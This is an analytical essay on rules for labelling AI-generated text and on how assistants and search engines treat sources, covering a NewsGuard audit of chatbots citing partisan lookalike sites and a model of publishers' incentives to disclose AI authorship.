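China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 2025. They cover text and require both a visible label and a machine-readable one in the file's metadata that identifies the service that generated the content. They encourage watermarks but don't require them.

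The rules have no general exception for text that a person has edited or checked. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

Platforms in China must check posts for metadata that identifies AI-generated content. If they find it, they label the post as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the use of AI, they label it as possibly AI-generated, and if they detect only traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI. An assistant could use similar wording to separate what a publisher has disclosed from what a detector has inferred. It would rarely have the metadata, though, because copied text loses it.

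California's AI Transparency Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires large providers to put machine-readable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text, so it needs no exception for text edited by humans, and it doesn't require any mark on the text an assistant reads on an ordinary web page.

### What assistants and search engines do now

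Developers' public rules for their models deal with sources in general terms. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec says that instructions on a web page have no authority over the model by default, which protects users against hijacking but not against false information, such as a wrong drug dose. Neither rule depends on whether a person or a model wrote the page.

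The search engine DuckDuckGo has let users hide AI-generated images since 2025, though the setting doesn't apply to text. In November 2025, the subscription search engine Kagi introduced SlopStop, which lets users report AI-generated pages and lowers the ranking of sites that mostly publish them. Google, by contrast, doesn't penalise a page just because a model wrote it.

Users can also get information about sources from a third party. In May 2026 NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news websites, announced that its browser extension would show a rating beside every source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Each site gets a score from 0 to 100 and a report on its owners, funding and credibility. OpenAI and Google don't supply these ratings, so users see them only if they install the extension, which costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*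 (2026).

NewsGuard also has its own chatbot, which excludes sources by publisher. It answers only from the about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard considers reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. This excludes unrated content farms without having to detect AI text, but it also excludes a pharmacist's personal website that NewsGuard hasn't reviewed.

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how seven chatbots treat partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. They collected 168 answers to election questions, apparently 24 from each chatbot. Novaknown reports that 81 of the answers (48.2%) cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, though other links may have followed.

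| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. A group called American Independent Media was behind the Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the Alaska Navigator. Readers could not have learned this from the sites' names. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated newspaper, reported it on August 7, seven weeks before the audit came out, so an assistant that searched for the publishers might have found it.

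These rates probably overstate how often chatbots cite such sites in answers about elections generally, since NewsGuard seems to have designed its prompts around twelve such sites. The ranking is also rough, because a rate of 54% measured from 24 answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. NewsGuard sells ratings of this kind, so it benefits from showing that chatbots need them. But the choice of questions can't easily explain why the chatbots didn't identify the site as partisan in 80 of the 81 answers that cited one.

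The audit covered who owned the sites, not whether AI wrote them. Ownership is often easier to establish than AI authorship because it leaves public records. If assistants omit even ownership, better AI detection alone is unlikely to make them describe their sources.

### When honesty pays

Allaham and Diakopoulos found no disclosure on any of the 200 flagged pages they checked. If those pages were a random sample, the true share of flagged pages with a disclosure is probably below 1.5%. Some authors may have used a model only to fix the language, and so had little to disclose. Most of the pages were probably online before Article 50 applied, so the result doesn't show whether the law is working.

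Discounting could make publishers even less willing to disclose AI text. Suppose assistants send V visits a month to a page they treat as ordinary, and reduce this by a fraction d if they know a model wrote it. A publisher who discloses the AI text gets (1 − d)V visits.

A publisher who hides it keeps all V visits unless the assistants find out, which happens with probability q. They then apply the discount and take away a further P visits as a penalty for hiding. On average, the publisher gets

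V − q(dV + P)

Honesty pays if this is less than (1 − d)V, which means that

P > dV(1 − q)/q

Without a penalty for hiding that a page is machine-generated, a publisher does better to hide it whenever detection is less than certain, because getting caught leaves the publisher no worse off than declaring it would have.

Suppose a page would get 100 visits a month, machine-generated text is discounted by 30%, and the chance of detection is 69%, Pangram's rate on the seven reported sites. A publisher who declares the text gets 70 visits. One who hides it gets 79.3 on average if detection brings only the same discount. The extra penalty for a detected page has to exceed 13.5 visits before declaring the text brings more visits than hiding it. The table gives the minimum penalty for other cases, including detection rates of 97%, roughly Pangram's rate on undisguised text, and 4%, the better of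 its results on text run through a humanizer.

| Chance of detection | 10% discount | 30% discount | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3 visits | 0.9 visits | 3.1 visits |
| 69% | 4.5 visits | 13.5 visits | 44.9 visits |
| 4% | 240 visits | 720 visits | 2,400 visits |

The harshest penalty an assistant can apply to the page itself is to exclude it. If the page would otherwise get V visits and the chance of detection is q, a publisher who hides AI text gets (1 − q)V visits on average. Disclosing the text brings more visits only if d, the discount on declared text, is less than q. With a 69% chance of detection, a 30% discount is low enough. With a 4% chance, the discount would have to be under 4%, which would hardly change an answer.

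If the assistant also excludes declared AI text, no penalty it applies to an undeclared page can give publishers a reason to declare, because declaring already gets the page excluded. Encouraging disclosure would then require an outside penalty, such as a fine.

The EU's fines may be too small to persuade small publishers to label AI-written pages. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of Article 50, but for small companies the lower limit applies. A content farm with a turnover of €100,000 therefore risks at most €3,000. If all of its income came from AI-written pages that assistants cite, a 30% discount would cost it €30,000 a year. Even if regulators fined every publisher that assistants caught, and the discount applied to those publishers too, honest labelling would pay only if the chance of detection were above 91%.

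An assistant could instead penalise the whole site when it catches one page. If a detector has a 4% chance of catching each disguised page, and its misses are independent, it has an 87% chance of catching at least one page in 50. But text from the same humanizer may well get past the detector every time. And with a false positive rate of 1%, about 40% of sites with 50 human-written pages would have at least one page wrongly flagged. To avoid penalising those sites, the assistant would have to wait for several flags, and small sites would rarely have enough.

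A discount might do some good if publishers could avoid it by having someone check their pages, much as EU law lets them avoid the label. Suppose each visit earns two cents and a pharmacist charges $60 to review a page. Avoiding a 30% discount on 100 visits a month is worth 60 cents, so the review would take more than eight years to pay for itself, compared with one month for a page with 10,000 monthly visits. Popular pages might get a review, but nobody would pay to review each of a content farm's 290,000 posts. The assistant would also need a way to confirm the review, such as a hospital's signature, because a site with made-up authors could also make up a pharmacist.

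A company that publishes a list of the best running shoes may mainly want assistants to name its own shoe, whether or not anyone visits the page. A label beside the link would probably do such a company little harm, because people click on so few cited sources. A discount that kept its list from influencing the answer would harm it much more. So an assistant that disclosed AI text without discounting it would give this publisher less reason to hide its use of AI.

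### Writing with help in a second language

A pharmacist in Warsaw might write a page in English about drug interactions. She knows the subject well, but her English is limited, so she has a model reword her draft, then checks every claim and publishes the page under her own name. She appears to meet the EU's conditions for leaving out the label, because she has reviewed the substance and taken editorial responsibility. Her page could still carry the model's watermark, and a detector might well flag it.

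If an assistant excluded flagged pages that had no declaration, she could expect to keep 36 of her 100 visits, assuming Pangram flagged her pages as often as it flagged lightly rewritten older abstracts (64%). A content farm that used a humanizer could expect to keep at least 96. She would do better to declare her use of AI and keep 70 visits after the 30% discount, although the law doesn't require a declaration and the knowledge on the page is her own. She could also buy a humanizer, or publish her own English and risk readers misunderstanding a warning.

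Writers like her would probably suffer this loss more often than native speakers. If detectors flagged web pages at the rates GPTZero flagged the master's applicants, 69% for international and 39% for domestic, then with a 30% discount on flagged pages, international writers would lose about 21% of their visits on average and domestic writers about 12%.

An assistant could discount pages less, or not at all, if their authors declare that a model only reworded their text. Content farms would then have an incentive to make the same declaration falsely. A pharmacist could support her declaration with her original draft, but a model can write a clumsy first draft too. Her professional registration would be better evidence because the assistant could check it against a public register, though it would still have to confirm that she published the page.

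She would also lose less if the assistant discounted only the claims it couldn't trace, but it would still discount what she has learned from her own patients.
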